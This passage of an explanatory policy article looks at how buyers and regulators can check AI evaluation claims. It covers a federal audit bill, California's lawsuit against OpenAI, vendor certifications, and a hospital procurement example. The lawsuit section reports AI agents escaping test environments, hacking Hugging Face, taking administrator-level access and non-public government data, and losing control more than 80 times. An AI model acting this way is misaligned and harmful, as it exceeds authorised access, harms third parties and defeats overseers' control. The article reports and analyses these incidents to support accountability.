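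This audit would show only whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. For that reason, "very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This standard is vague, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree about it.

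Some of the rules for verifiers would reduce the influence developers now have over evaluators, although developers would still choose their verifiers. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The verifier would have to describe any material limits on its access. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act on its advice.

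The rules for the yearly audit are weaker and less clear. The developer, not the auditor, would publish the audit report, with redactions. One clause would give the Commerce Department a redacted copy, but another would require developers to send the department an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication. In a statement quoted by Capitol Releases, the auditing nonprofit AVERI called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked for clearer auditing provisions.

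The bill prohibits developers from knowingly making an inaccurate statement or conveying "a false impression" in the report they publish with a model. The ban could therefore cover a sentence that is true but misleading. It is otherwise narrow, because it does not apply to launch announcements or other public claims, and prosecutors would have to show that the developer knew. Each day of a violation counts separately, so a false statement left in place for 30 days could cost up to $30 million. The bill also makes any loss of control of a frontier model a reportable incident, even if no one is hurt.

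The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of state laws that the July version of the bill would override. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports a common objection that the state laws would lapse before the federal rules were ready. For example, the first yearly audits would not be due until a year after the bill became law.

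On 19 November, Trahan released an outline, but not the full text, of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the area in which METR and Anthropic have struggled to agree on a clear public account. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, which may help her. But the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced.

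### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorisation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. He also alleges that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

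For anyone who relies on evaluation claims, Bonta's most relevant allegation is that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also calls the company's broader promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

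"Constant oversight" is a claim about how OpenAI ran its tests, so staff messages, monitoring logs and alerts could help prove or disprove it. There is already some evidence against it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. OpenAI could argue that words like "strict" are too vague to be false, or that strict controls can still fail. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, only that its statements were likely to mislead the public.

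In the complaint, California also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No system card has disclosed this number, and NPR notes that it is higher than what OpenAI had disclosed publicly and what outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. To judge how serious the incidents were, a reader would need to know what counted as losing control, what the agents did in each case, and how many tests OpenAI ran.

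The complaint describes some incidents in more detail, alleging that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

Before suing OpenAI, California tried to get the details by subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced the subpoena around the start of October, in an inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models. The complaint describes the company's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), which cites CyberScoop. Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown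 because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told the radio reporter Rachael Myrow that it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and to its stronger safeguards. The comparison with other labs is fair, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems gained unauthorized access, but it doesn't address the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own testing.

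The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty could be trivial or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted each misleading communication as a violation, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million.

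No court has ruled on any of the allegations. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that California's lawsuit could still produce better evidence than any of the state's transparency laws, because each side can demand documents from the other before trial. Myrow adds that a settlement could prevent this. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

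### What certificates and contracts attest to

A customer cannot subpoena a supplier and usually receives standard documents instead. Most of these cover the supplier's organisation and contain little information about its model.

| Document | Who stands behind it | What it attests to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The supplier has controls over security and, if it chooses, privacy and other areas | Whether the model's answers are right |
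| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The supplier has a system for managing AI risks and follows it | What its tests found |
| Supplier questionnaire | The supplier | Whatever the supplier answered | Whether the answers are true |
| Contract warranty | The supplier | A promise that certain facts are true, with compensation if they aren't | Whether they are true |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An accredited auditor | An AI agent met a set of requirements, including technical tests | Performance on the customer's own work |

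For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses whether a company's controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also checks whether they worked over a period of months. For example, the accountant might pick 25 people who left the company, check that each lost access to customer data, and list any failures in the report. This is good evidence about data security. But a software company's report can exclude its suppliers, including the developer of the AI model it uses, so the customer should check which companies the report covers.

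ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate of compliance with it is not evidence about test results. Suppose a developer's procedure requires staff to test every model for dangerous medical advice and two managers to review the results. The tests find dangerous advice in 8% of answers. The managers record the figure, decide it is acceptable, and release the model. A certifier inspects the paperwork, finds that everyone followed the procedure, and issues an accurate certificate, but the customer does not learn about the 8% from it.

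RockCyber's *Third-Party AI Assurance Evidence* (2026), a guide for buyers from a security consultancy, makes a similar argument. It treats the standard as internal guidance that cannot provide the same trust as an outside assessment. This slightly understates the certificate's value, because an outsider does inspect the company, though only its management process. RockCyber also advises buyers to ask when the supplier gathered the underlying evidence instead of relying on the certificate's date, since the supplier may have changed the system in the meantime.

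A questionnaire is the weakest of these documents by itself, because nobody checks the supplier's answers. It is more useful if the contract makes the answers binding, because the customer can then claim compensation for a false one. Even so, such a warranty mainly determines who pays if something goes wrong, and suppliers often cap their liability at about a year's fees, which may be a small fraction of the harm.

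AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which connects certification to insurance for AI agents. It is closer to what a customer needs, because certification includes technical tests of the agent, such as attempts to make it leak data or ignore its instructions. An insurer also has a reason to assess the risk accurately, because it loses money if it doesn't. But an insurance policy shows only that the insurer would accept certain risks at a certain price, and the customer has to read the exclusions. Insurers also rely on what the applicant tells them.

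### A hospital buys a model

Suppose a hospital wants an AI product that drafts discharge summaries, the documents that tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. A software company sells one that runs on a frontier developer's model. The salesperson claims that the drafts are accurate, patient data is safe, and the model ignores malicious instructions hidden in documents.

The hospital can test accuracy better than anyone else. It could take 300 past cases and ask its doctors to compare each AI-drafted summary with the patient's notes, looking for missing medicines and invented diagnoses. It should mix in summaries written by its own staff, without telling the reviewers which are which, because people also make mistakes. The notes are real and have never been published, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on them or to detect that it is being tested. The hospital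 must test the product exactly as it will use it, with the same model version, instructions and connections to other systems.

If the doctors find no serious error in 300 drafts, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year could still have up to about 200 serious errors a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the doctors would need to review 2,995 drafts without finding a serious error. Few hospitals could review that many before buying, so it makes more sense to have a doctor check every draft and to keep counting errors after the purchase.

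A test on past cases covers only the version tested, so the hospital needs the contract to name that version, require notice before the supplier changes it, and allow time to test again. The contract should also prohibit training on patient data, set a deadline for reporting incidents, and require the supplier to keep the records behind any score the hospital relied on. The supplier can't promise much about the underlying model unless the model's developer has made the same promises to the supplier, so the hospital should ask to see those terms.

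The hospital cannot verify some claims through its own tests or its contract. The contract can forbid the supplier to keep patient data, but the hospital cannot see whether the supplier complies. A SOC 2 Type 2 report helps to check this if it covers the relevant controls at both companies. The hospital can also plant a few malicious instructions in test documents, but a specialist security firm will try attacks that hospital staff wouldn't think of.

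| Claim | Where the hospital can get the evidence |
|---|---|
| The drafts are accurate | Its own test on past cases |
| The drafts are as good as a doctor's | The same test, with staff-written summaries mixed in |
| The model will not change without warning | The contract |
| The supplier will report incidents promptly | The contract |
| The supplier protects patient data | An accountant's report, backed by the contract |
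| The model resists hidden instructions | A specialist tester, plus a few tests of its own |
| The developer monitors its models as it claims | An evaluator with access inside the developer |

A single hospital can't afford an audit of a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues estimated that their most basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Twenty hospitals could afford to split that, at $15,000 to $30,000 each. The developer would still have to agree to give the auditor access, but a large group of buyers has a better chance of persuading it than a single hospital does.

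### What to ask for

Customers should limit their requests to the claims their decision depends on. For each of these, a buyer can ask the supplier for:

1. The exact version tested, its safeguards and settings, and any differences from the product on sale.
2. The number of cases, failures and excluded runs, the dates, and the uncertainty of the result.
3. Any outside evaluator's own report, with a statement of who paid, what the evaluator could see, and what the developer removed or had the right to approve.
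4. The full SOC 2 report and the scope of each certificate, including any suppliers left out.
5. A warranty that these answers are true, and the right to test again after a change.

A regulator with legal powers should ask for more. The most useful document is probably a list of every relevant evaluation the developer ran on the model, including unpublished ones, because a regulator can't request records of tests it doesn't know about. The regulator can then choose some of the records at random and compare them with the public summaries. It should also order the developer to preserve everything else, get outside evaluators' reports directly from the evaluators, and have a named executive sign the developer's answers.

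Many suppliers will have little evidence to offer. RockCyber recommends that a buyer in this position interview the supplier's engineers and data managers, then record the remaining risk, the name of the person responsible for it, and the events that would trigger a new review. The hospital could also start with one ward and require a doctor to approve every draft until it has collected enough evidence of its own.
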